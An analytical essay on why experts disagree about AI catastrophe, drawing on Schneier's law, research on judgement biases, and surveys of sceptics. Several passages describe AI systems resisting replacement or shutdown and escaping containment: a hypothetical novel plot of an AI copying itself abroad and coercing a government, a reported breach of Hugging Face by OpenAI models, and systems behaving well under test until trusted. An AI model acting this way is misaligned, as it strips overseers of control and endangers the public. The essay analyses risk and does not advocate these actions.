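
### From ciphers to AI

Applied to a sceptic about AI risk, the argument from Schneier's law goes like this:

1. A designer's failure to find a flaw in his own system is little evidence that it has none.
2. A sceptic who can't think of a way for AI to cause a catastrophe is in the designer's position.
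3. So her failure is little evidence that there is no way.

People who go further and conclude that a catastrophe is likely would also have to show that a way for it to happen probably exists, that something will find it, and that people could not recover afterwards. Schneier's law doesn't show any of this. No one has publicly broken 36 of the 69 ciphers, so even inferring that somebody else can break a cipher because its designer can't would be unreliable.

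The record in cryptography supports the first premise well. The comparison between sceptic and designer fits some sceptics better than others. Suppose a friend tells a sceptic that an AI system might copy itself to another computer, and she answers that its developers could cut it off from the network. He says the system might persuade an employee to reconnect it, and she answers that two employees would have to agree. After a few more rounds he runs out of ideas, and she concludes that the system would be safe. Her conclusion deserves about as much trust as the fourth algorithm from Schneier's client, because she too patched each hole as somebody found it.

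Yann LeCun proposes building objectives into an AI system so that it can't violate them. This is also a design, and his confidence in it is a designer's confidence. By contrast, a sceptic who thinks a shortage of computing power will prevent an intelligence explosion is making a claim about the world, and its truth doesn't depend on her skill at finding loopholes. A critic should examine her assumptions, as a codebreaker attacks the assumptions of a proof of security.

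### Is there an adversary?

Unlike a storm hitting a roof, an attacker searches a cipher for its weakest point. If AI systems fail only as roofs do, with nothing searching for their weaknesses, engineers can treat the failures as accidents, and long runs of clean tests are informative in a way they aren't for ciphers.

Criminals and hostile governments will certainly look for ways to misuse AI. But few of them want humanity to die out, so they are more a reason to worry about crime and sabotage than about extinction. In a permanent loss of control, the adversary would more likely be the AI system itself. A system that persistently pursues a goal may try one way after another to get past a barrier, and a more capable system can try more of them. OpenAI's models got past a barrier when they broke into Hugging Face.

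A system can search for gaps without any desire to dominate people. LeCun could fairly answer that these models had no such desire, but designers would still face an adversary. That changes only if capable systems turn out not to pursue goals persistently, and the comparison with Stockfish also assumed that they do.

Even a determined adversary can be in a weak position. Schneier's example is a slot machine that a thief could open with a drill. It is safe enough on a casino floor, among guards and cameras, but not if a customer can take it home for a month. Cryptographers have to assume the attacker has that kind of access, because he can study a published cipher for as long as he likes. AI developers can keep a system under their control and watch what it does. That advantage supports sceptics who expect people to catch problems early. It shrinks when a company releases a model for anyone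 to run, or when a system can tell whether anyone is watching.

### Proof of a break

Cryptographers can quickly settle an argument about whether an attack works. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, a talk given within days of the attack, Sutherland (2022) offered to solve a $50,000 challenge set by Microsoft in less than five minutes on a single core. The challenge used a scaled-down version of SIKE, but anyone who still doubted the attack could run the code. False alarms also come to light. Bernstein reports that NIST claimed to have an attack on one submission, pqNTRUSign, and later admitted that it had no concrete attack.

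Nobody can demonstrate an AI catastrophe in this way, so concerned experts who are wrong may never have to admit it. Nor can anyone count how many of their warnings were sound, as Bernstein counted failed ciphers. Experts cannot use the 48% failure rate for ciphers to estimate the risk from AI.

The lack of a demonstration doesn't support the sceptic either. In cryptography, a weakness can be proved quickly only after somebody has found the attack. Until then, an insecure system works as well as a secure one. SIKE, for example, would have passed any test of whether two computers could agree on a key. A text reposted to a mailing list as *The Cult of Schneier* contrasts cryptography with brain surgery. A doctor who has learned to operate from a book discovers his mistake when the patient dies, but the designer of an insecure cipher gets no such feedback until someone takes the time to break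 it.

People can still demonstrate parts of the argument about AI. If a developer says a container will hold a certain model, testers can prove the developer wrong by getting the model out. They can't prove in the same way that the model would then take control of anything important, which is the step sceptics most often doubt.

### Insecure systems that people live with

*Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*, a 2019 essay by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, may offer the best objection to drawing frightening conclusions from computer security. Odlyzko argues that the world does remarkably well even though security breaches keep increasing. The giant digital disasters that people predicted have not happened, and society gets by with improvised repairs and protections it already used in the physical world.

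In June 1999 Schneier told an audience that somebody would break the copy protection on DVDs within the year, though he did not say how. Programmers published a way round it that October. So an expert can foresee a failure without knowing how it will happen, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim to do for AI. But the film industry went on selling DVDs profitably for years, so anyone who had inferred the industry's ruin from the flaw would have been wrong.

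The usual reply to Odlyzko is that people cope with breaches they can recover from, but they could not recover from extinction. After a breach, for example, a bank can refund a customer, and NIST could drop SIKE before the world came to depend on it. Odlyzko's evidence also comes from attacks by people, many of whom wanted money, and a thief needs the bank to stay in business. It is weak evidence about an adversary that doesn't need human society to keep working.

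This reply is sound, but it assumes that a flaw would lead straight to an irreversible disaster. In most systems, an attacker who gets past one safeguard meets another. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries traffic for many websites, reported that most of its human visitors' traffic now uses post-quantum encryption. Websites commonly combine the new cipher with an older one, so an attacker would have to break both. If an AI catastrophe also required a series of failures, people might notice an early one and respond, as Hugging Face did when it contained the intrusion. Concerned experts need to explain why the later safeguards would fail too, perhaps because they share a blind spot or because the system acts faster than people can respond.

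### Whose word counts

Schneier's law is a reason to distrust designers who vouch for their own work, including experts, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to trust experts over amateurs. The law covers "the best cryptographer" as well as the amateur, and experts designed many of the 69 ciphers. Schneier does give more weight to a cipher that one of the world's best cryptographers has failed to break, but he says only that such a cipher is worth looking at.

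In AI, that description fits a company executive who says the company's model is safe, but not one who warns that it may be dangerous, since he isn't claiming to have found no flaws. The law doesn't make his warning correct, though, and anyone who wants to rely on the warning needs some other reason to think he is a good judge of the danger.

Schneier advises listening to people who are good at breaking things, but those people disagree about AI catastrophe. The security researcher Dawn Song signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while Heidy Khlaaf thinks such warnings lack quantifiable evidence. Schneier coined the phrase "movie-plot threats" for vivid dangers that distract people from likelier ones. Skill at breaking systems qualifies someone to judge whether a particular safeguard will hold, but it is a weaker qualification for judging whether humanity will survive, which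 also depends on what the AI would do if the safeguard failed and how people would respond.

The comparison with cryptography holds up well for particular safeguards. When a developer says that an AI system can't get out of its container or override its instructions, the developer's own failure to find a way is almost worthless as evidence. The useful evidence is who else has tried, for how long, and how much they knew about the design. Schneier's company declined to test products as sealed boxes because its testers wasted time working out how the products were built. It asked for the source code and design documents instead. A sceptic whose confidence depends on a safeguard should want outsiders to have attacked it with the same access. If she instead thinks that AI systems will never pursue goals of their own, she isn't relying on a safeguard, and Schneier's law gives her no reason to change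 her mind.

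## How ease of imagining changes judgements of likelihood

People judging the chance of an AI catastrophe have less evidence than a cryptographer, who can test a hunch about a cipher by attacking it. Many of them rely, knowingly or not, on how easily they can picture a catastrophe. Psychologists use the term "availability heuristic" for judging an event likely if examples of it are easy to recall or imagine.

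Judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones. In *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died from each of 41 causes. They knew roughly which causes killed the most people, but they thought murder killed about as many as strokes, when strokes actually killed about eleven times as many. Two newspapers had printed about three times as many articles on murders as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost a hundred times as many people.

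People who misjudge the risk of a stroke can correct themselves by looking up the statistics. No AI catastrophe has happened, so people imagining one think of films, news stories and other people's arguments, and they have no statistics to check their impressions against.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one to test whether people notice what a list of problems leaves out. Their tree of reasons a car might not start had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts belonged to each branch. Other students did the same with a tree that lacked three of the six main branches. If this second group had allowed for the missing causes, they would have added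 the full share for those causes to "all other problems". The table shows the share they actually put there.

| Judges and missing branches | Full tree | Shortened tree | Correct share, going by the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| Students; no battery, fuel system or engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

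Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. They did a little better than that description suggests, moving about two-fifths of the way to the correct share, while students with the same shortened tree moved about a sixth of the way. Only 29 mechanics took part, so this difference could be partly luck.

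Later researchers have found the same effect with other trees and other professionals, but they disagree about its cause. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people may assign a missing cause to a remaining branch. Someone who remembers that starter cables corrode, for example, could reasonably count that as battery trouble. This probably explains part of the effect, but not why people who saw a shortened tree in a second study by Fischhoff's team thought cars would fail to start less often overall. Relabelling the causes would have given them no reason to lower the total.

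If a sceptic's list of possible AI disasters is incomplete, the likelihood she assigns to "something else" will probably be too low to account for the disasters she left out.

Experience can also lead people to underestimate how bad a disaster could be. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates found that people on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. People who could easily picture a flood still couldn't picture one larger than any they had seen.

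### Unpacking "something else"

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an explanation of why a vague heading gets too little weight. They propose that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is then:

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

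People usually think of less when given a broad description than when its parts are named separately. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths had natural causes. Other students separately estimated the share of deaths from heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes", and their answers added up to 73%.

Dividing an outcome into parts could change someone's estimate of AI risk even if she learns no new facts. Suppose she gives "an AI catastrophe" a support of 10 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 90, so she puts the risk at 10%. (All the figures here are invented.) A speaker then divides the catastrophe into four routes, and she gives each a support of 5. The totals are now 20 against 90, and her estimate rises to 18%. If the speaker had instead left the catastrophe whole and divided the good outcome into "progress stalls", "engineers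 fix the faults" and "governments step in", with a support of 60 each, the totals would have been 10 against 180, and her estimate would have fallen to about 5%.

Unpacking doesn't always make something seem more likely, however. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that people thought a category less likely when it was unpacked into atypical examples. In seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people who learned the probability of each pathway to an outcome lowered their estimate of the outcome itself, apparently because each pathway's probability was small. So a list of ten routes to an AI catastrophe might alarm readers, while the same list with "1%" beside each route might reassure them, even though ten separate routes at 1% add up to 10%.

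### Trying to imagine and failing

Steven Sherman and colleagues studied what happens when people try to imagine something and find it hard. Their 1985 experiment was republished as Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. They told students that an illness, which they had made up, was spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles. Others read about vague disorientation and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also imagined having the disease.

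Imagining the headaches made students think they were more likely to catch the disease. Students who tried to imagine the inflamed liver rated their risk lower than did students who had only read about the disease. They seem to have taken the difficulty of picturing the disease as a sign that it was unlikely. Later researchers, using a fictitious disease, also found that imagining its symptoms changed students' sense of their own risk.

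This result suggests that telling sceptics to try harder to imagine an AI takeover may backfire. A sceptic who makes an honest effort but forms only a vague picture may end up less worried than before. She would then be underrating the possibility because she had tried to imagine it, even though her view would look to others like a failure of imagination.

### Detailed stories

The opposite error, judging an event too likely because it is easy to imagine, is at least as well documented. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a survey from April 1982 that asked 245 students about disasters that might happen the following year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood,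 and their average was 3.1%. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because every flood caused by a Californian earthquake is also a flood in North America.

Professional forecasters did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, one group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. A second group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the scenario more convincing.

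The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Its best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the mistake.

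Researchers have replicated the Linda result many times but disagree about what it means. Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most so-called cognitive illusions do not violate probability theory. One of his reasons is that many statisticians apply probability only to repeatable events, so they would not apply it to one particular woman's job. In everyday speech, "probable" can also mean something like "plausible".

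Tversky and Kahneman had already partly answered this objection. They offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could win only if the first one also won. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which was the worse bet, even though they didn't need to interpret the word "probable". Kahneman later ran joint experiments with Ralph Hertwig, who shared many of Gigerenzer's objections, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed afterwards.

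Merely imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would, and those who imagined Gerald Ford winning were more likely to predict a Ford victory. The effect can extend to behaviour. Sherman and colleagues cite a study in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

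Other teams have found similar effects when people imagined committing a crime or winning a prize, but the effect may depend on who is imagining. *Imagining a Personalized Scenario Selectively Increases Perceived Risk of Viral Transmission* (Sinclair, Stanley and colleagues, 2021) reports that, during the coronavirus pandemic, imagining a personalised scenario raised perceived risk particularly among older adults.

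### Two readers of one scenario

Suppose a novelist publishes this story. In 2031 a company puts an AI system in charge of its research. The system learns that the company plans to replace it and copies itself to rented computers abroad. It earns money by writing software under false names, hires people to run errands, and spends two years making itself indispensable to power grids and ports. When a government tries to shut it down, six countries lose power and the government gives up.

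A reader gripped by the book put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 1% before she read it, and now thinks its story has a 5% chance of coming true. Both estimates can't be right, because the story is only one of the ways a catastrophe could happen. She might get a better estimate by considering each step the story requires. The company has to hand over its research. The system has to resist replacement, escape, and go two years without being stopped. The grids and ports have to come to depend on it, and the government has to surrender. If she gives each of these six steps an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the story has a probability of about 1.6%. Details such as the date and the six countries lower that probability further, even though they make the story more vivid.

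But she needn't go back to exactly 1%. If she had never considered that a system might protect itself by becoming indispensable, the novelist has shown her a route she had missed. She should then raise her total by the probability of that route, minus whatever her allowance for "something else" already covered.

Another reader finds the story absurd because he can't picture how software would make itself indispensable to a port, but this may only show how little he knows about ports. A port engineer might picture it easily, then remember that the staff can work the cranes by hand. Her objection is evidence against the story because it rests on a specific obstacle, but it removes only one route to catastrophe. If the second reader had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, including 0.2 percentage points for this story, rejecting it entirely would lower his estimate to 4.8%.

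The two readers' reactions to the story depend very little on whether AI is dangerous. Stories of ruin are easy to tell, as Tyler Cowen observed, and a much cleverer system's plan would be hard to picture whether or not it would work. Both reactions therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so neither is strong evidence about the danger.

Stories can also be falsely reassuring. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, seem likelier than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A developer's safety plan tends to set out such a series of steps, including what engineers will test, what they will monitor and when they will intervene, so its success is easy to picture. People may underrate the chance of failure because no single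 story describes it.

### Movie-plot threats

Vivid scenarios also affect where people spend money. In 2005 Bruce Schneier complained that American officials were defending the country against "movie-plot threats", such as terrorists with crop dusters or scuba gear. He argued that a defence against one plot works only if they guess the plot correctly. If a city spends its budget on guarding the subway, terrorists can bomb a bus. Schneier didn't claim that the movie-plot attacks were impossible, but he preferred intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the attackers choose to do.

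By the same reasoning, officials who had just read the novel would do better to adopt measures that work against many routes than to put all their effort into protecting ports. Such measures include requiring companies to report incidents and letting outsiders test the companies' safeguards by attacking them. But because nobody could recover from an AI catastrophe, more of the effort has to go into prevention and early detection than Schneier advises.

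Slovic and colleagues point out that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Publishing frightening scenarios to draw attention to a risk will probably have this effect too. Leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms, soon regretted telling the public about its remote risks, because the scariest speculation got the most publicity.

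### Remedies

The best-known remedy is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised for teams about to start a project. The members assume that the project has already failed, and each writes down why. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington.

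Mitchell and her colleagues counted and classified the reasons people gave for an event but had no way to tell whether the reasons were correct, so their study doesn't support so strong a claim. People who treated the event as certain gave more reasons, an increase usually put at between a quarter and a third, and more of those reasons were specific. The certainty seems to have caused these differences, since placing the event in the past made little difference by itself.

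In 2010 Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem on 178 people who were assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. But nobody knew whether the plan would have worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

A premortem can therefore help a team find failure modes, but it is a poor way to judge how likely they are. A team that assumes an AI catastrophe has happened will find reasons for it even if the risk is tiny, and Carroll's experiment suggests that its members will end up more worried. They could partly correct for this by repeating the exercise, this time assuming that the century has passed safely and explaining how.

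Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested another remedy in 1980. They gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how confident they were in their choice. People who first listed reasons for and against both answers judged their own accuracy markedly better than people who didn't. In a second experiment, participants chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or both. Writing only a supporting reason didn't improve how well they judged their accuracy, perhaps because they had already thought of some. Writing only a contrary reason helped, though less than listing all the reasons had in the first experiment.

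Sceptics and concerned experts should therefore look for the best reasons against their own view of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, since they will gain little by rehearsing the reasons for it. It may be wise to ask them for only a few, because someone who struggles to find a tenth could take the difficulty as proof that she was right all along, much as Sherman's students thought a disease less likely when they struggled to imagine symptoms such as an inflamed liver.

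The remedy with the clearest numbers is also the simplest. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In this version, 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure than the first, which is impossible. The researchers then changed the questions in small ways:

| Version of the questions | Students who made the mistake |
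|---|---|
| Original, in percentages | 65% |
| Also asked first what percentage of the men were over 55 | 31% |
| Asked for numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

The students didn't need to be taught any probability theory, because the new questions made it easier to see that one group of men was part of the other. Someone about to read a detailed AI scenario can use the same method. She first writes down the chance of an AI catastrophe by any route, then estimates how many of 100 such catastrophes would follow the scenario. If her answers are 2% and 5, then however well the scenario is written, her estimate of its probability is one in a thousand.

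## Whether sceptics about AI risk have failed to imagine it

Concerned experts and sceptics both tend to judge dangers by how easily they come to mind, so this habit doesn't show that sceptics about AI risk have overlooked anything. If they have, we would expect many of them to be unfamiliar with the arguments for concern, and to become more worried once they learn them. Several researchers have gathered evidence on both points.

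### Who knows the argument

In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about their views on AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used 42 of these interviews to build a survey. Field used an AI model to help extract the main objections and reworded the top nine as statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

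Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated the statements and said how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as getting resources and avoiding being switched off. People do this too. Someone who wants to open a bakery will probably start by trying to get money, and so will someone who wants to sail round the world. The tendency matters because it would make a system dangerous even without any hostile purpose.

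In Field's results, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that "only 21%" had heard of the term, but this doesn't match the paper's table. In the main text, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak. At 0.23, it means that differences in familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Most of the other correlations between knowing safety terms and being concerned ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. Among people familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% believed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

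Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with its premises. That may be true of some respondents, but people can also become familiar with the research because they are worried. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's own work. Safety researchers learn the vocabulary for their job, and many presumably chose the job because they were already worried. Their agreement that people overstate the risks averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. If the safety researchers also knew the terms better than everyone else by, say, one and a half standard deviations, this small group would produce a correlation of about 0.17 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views.

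A person can also have an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea called instrumental convergence. 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate them. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, so they had hardly dismissed the subject.

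Some answers are hard to classify. One respondent, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, named the idea that AI systems will become conscious and try to eliminate people, as in films. Concerned experts would also call that a misconception, because a system needn't be conscious to be dangerous. The respondent may have known this, or may have thought that ruling out the film scenario also ruled out the danger.

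Field also tested whether reading about the danger changed people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so Field would probably have missed a modest effect. Someone who knows little about a subject also won't learn much of it from five minutes of reading.

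An hour's discussion had more effect, at least on newcomers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a discussion in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin raised objections. Of the 15 who had known a little about the argument, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

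These newcomers may have learned of a danger they had overlooked, or a persuasive speaker may have swayed them. The audience had chosen to attend, and their median estimate beforehand was already around 50%, so the event is weak evidence about sceptics. Kestin and Soares, unlike Field, found no significant link between how much people already knew and how worried they were when they arrived.

### Eighty hours with the other side

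A better test would give committed sceptics far more time with the arguments and with people who believe them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried this after an earlier forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes that tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts) debated threats to humanity for four months without changing each other's views much. Scott Alexander and others suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk.

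*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the follow-up, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded the study, recommended some of them.

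The sceptics read a series of essays on the importance of AI and questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the organisers asked each to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
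|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

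Rosenberg and colleagues used "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This excludes a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive, so the sceptics might have given a probability higher than 0.12% if the definition had included it.

The sceptics understood what they were rejecting. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments for each side, and the sceptics' list for the concerned side closely matched that side's own. They mentioned instrumental convergence, the speed of progress, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and the commercial pressure to be careless. One sceptic, apparently writing in an opponent's voice, complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". The sceptics could also say where they thought the case for the danger went wrong.

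The sceptical participants thought it would take much longer for AI to surpass people at everything that matters, including physical work. They doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that led them to kill people, thought that killing everyone would be very hard, and expected society to respond to the danger. The concerned participants disagreed on each point.

The two groups also set up the problem differently. Several sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their chances. With six such things at 30% each (the figures here are mine), the risk of extinction is 0.07%. Some concerned participants listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive. With six such things at 90% each, the risk is 47%. The arithmetic is correct both times, but the sceptics assume that humanity survives if anything on their list doesn't happen,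 while the concerned participants assume that it dies out if anything on theirs doesn't.

Each side could defend its starting point. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants pointed to the large animals that died out on most continents after people arrived.

### Why their views barely moved

After 80 hours of study, the sceptics' estimated odds of a catastrophe had risen by a factor of only 1.2. The concerned participants' odds had fallen by a factor of about 1.3, and three of the six who lowered their estimates cited the growing response from governments and the public. Ignorance of the arguments, which that much study should have remedied, is therefore a poor explanation for these sceptics' views. It could still explain other people's, because the organisers had chosen sceptics who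 gave high-quality reasons, and anyone the tournament had already persuaded would have been ineligible.

One reason the groups changed their views so little is that they began with very different priors and mostly exchanged arguments, which aren't new evidence about what AI will do. A sceptic who has already allowed for an argument has no reason to change her credence when she hears it again.

The groups also distrusted each other's judgement. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. Concerned participants would have become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates. The sceptics said they would learn more if superforecasters became concerned.

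Pride or group loyalty may also have played a part, though people in other fields are slow to change their minds after working with opponents too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some change of belief after such a project, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

Finally, a person may be able to recite an argument without taking it seriously, as NORAD's planners did with the hijacked airliner. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding of an argument than the ability to summarise it. One sceptic's estimate of 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, supports this suspicion, because it seems impossible to justify for a technology nobody has built. To be that sure, a person would need more confidence in her theory of AI than almost anyone should have in any theory.

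Most of the sceptics were less extreme, and the median sceptic could name evidence that would change her mind. She gave a 1% chance that METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the outside world. Such a finding would raise her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant thought the finding 25% likely, and without it would lower their estimate of the risk only from 25% to about 23%. Answering this question, one of the best the groups found, would therefore close only about 5% of the gap between them on average.

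OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the question requires all three abilities, and people contained that breach. The breach should still make a sceptic reconsider whether 1% was too low.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the specialists'. The superforecasters' error also weakens the sceptics' case where it relies on AI taking centuries to overtake people, but it has little bearing on whether AI would want to kill anyone.

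### What considered sceptics believe

Public sceptics also tend to have a rival theory of what AI will do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker and looked for the premises on which the two sides first disagreed. On average, about 40% of these disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

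Present facts made up 39% of the premises the guests used, so they disagreed about facts much less often than they cited them. This counts against the idea that optimists on the podcast hadn't heard the news about AI. But the guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and the reasons they gave on air may not be the ones that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues also relied on AI models for most of the sorting, though two people checked the extracted arguments of thirty speakers.

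One of the pairs was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Both treated extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with discoveries spreading so quickly through the industry that nobody gains a lasting lead. If a hostile system tried to manipulate someone, he said, it would first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. He expects people to find countermeasures to AI, as they always have with new technologies.

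Yampolskiy replied that there is no second chance after extinction, and that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a bug. That standard is too high, because most bugs don't kill anyone. But he is right that LeCun's history of countermeasures comes from harms that people survived, such as spam, where a filter can let through one message in a thousand and still be useful.

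LeCun's other argument is that AI systems need not share the human drive to dominate. Concerned experts answer with instrumental convergence. In Stuart Russell's well-known example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if it has no urge to dominate anyone, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun's built-in objectives would forbid harmful ways of getting the coffee, provided engineers could state them correctly and make the robot obey them. But today's leading systems get their behaviour mostly from training, and LeCun thinks they have the wrong design. His argument may be a good reason to build AI differently, but it offers little reassurance about the systems companies are building now.

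The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a new ability in the laboratory changes the world only as fast as people can reorganise their work around it. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, and think people can limit the power they give AI systems even if the systems become very capable.

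They apply this to the story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and destroys humanity to get the materials. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gave it that much power, and that one that interpreted orders so absurdly would fail early. They also want people to audit and monitor AI systems and restrict what the systems can access, as engineers already do with other dangerous machinery, so that safety doesn't depend on every system having good goals.

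Concerned experts reply to each part. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories may not slow down AI companies, which can use a new system in their own research as soon as it works. The loop that Chan and colleagues describe doesn't require anyone else to adopt the system. A system that recognises a test may also behave well in minor jobs until it has an important one, and companies facing competition may be tempted to skip the trial period. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly respond that a system would need more than intelligence to turn a lead in research into power over the world. The two sides disagree about how institutions behave under pressure, which better imagination alone won't settle.

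### Looking away

Yoshua Bengio's own account is better evidence that the charge is sometimes true. He has said that he came across arguments about catastrophic AI risk, partly through his students, years before he took them seriously. He had assumed that human-level AI was a long way off, and he changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He now thinks he avoided the subject partly because he wanted to feel good about his work.

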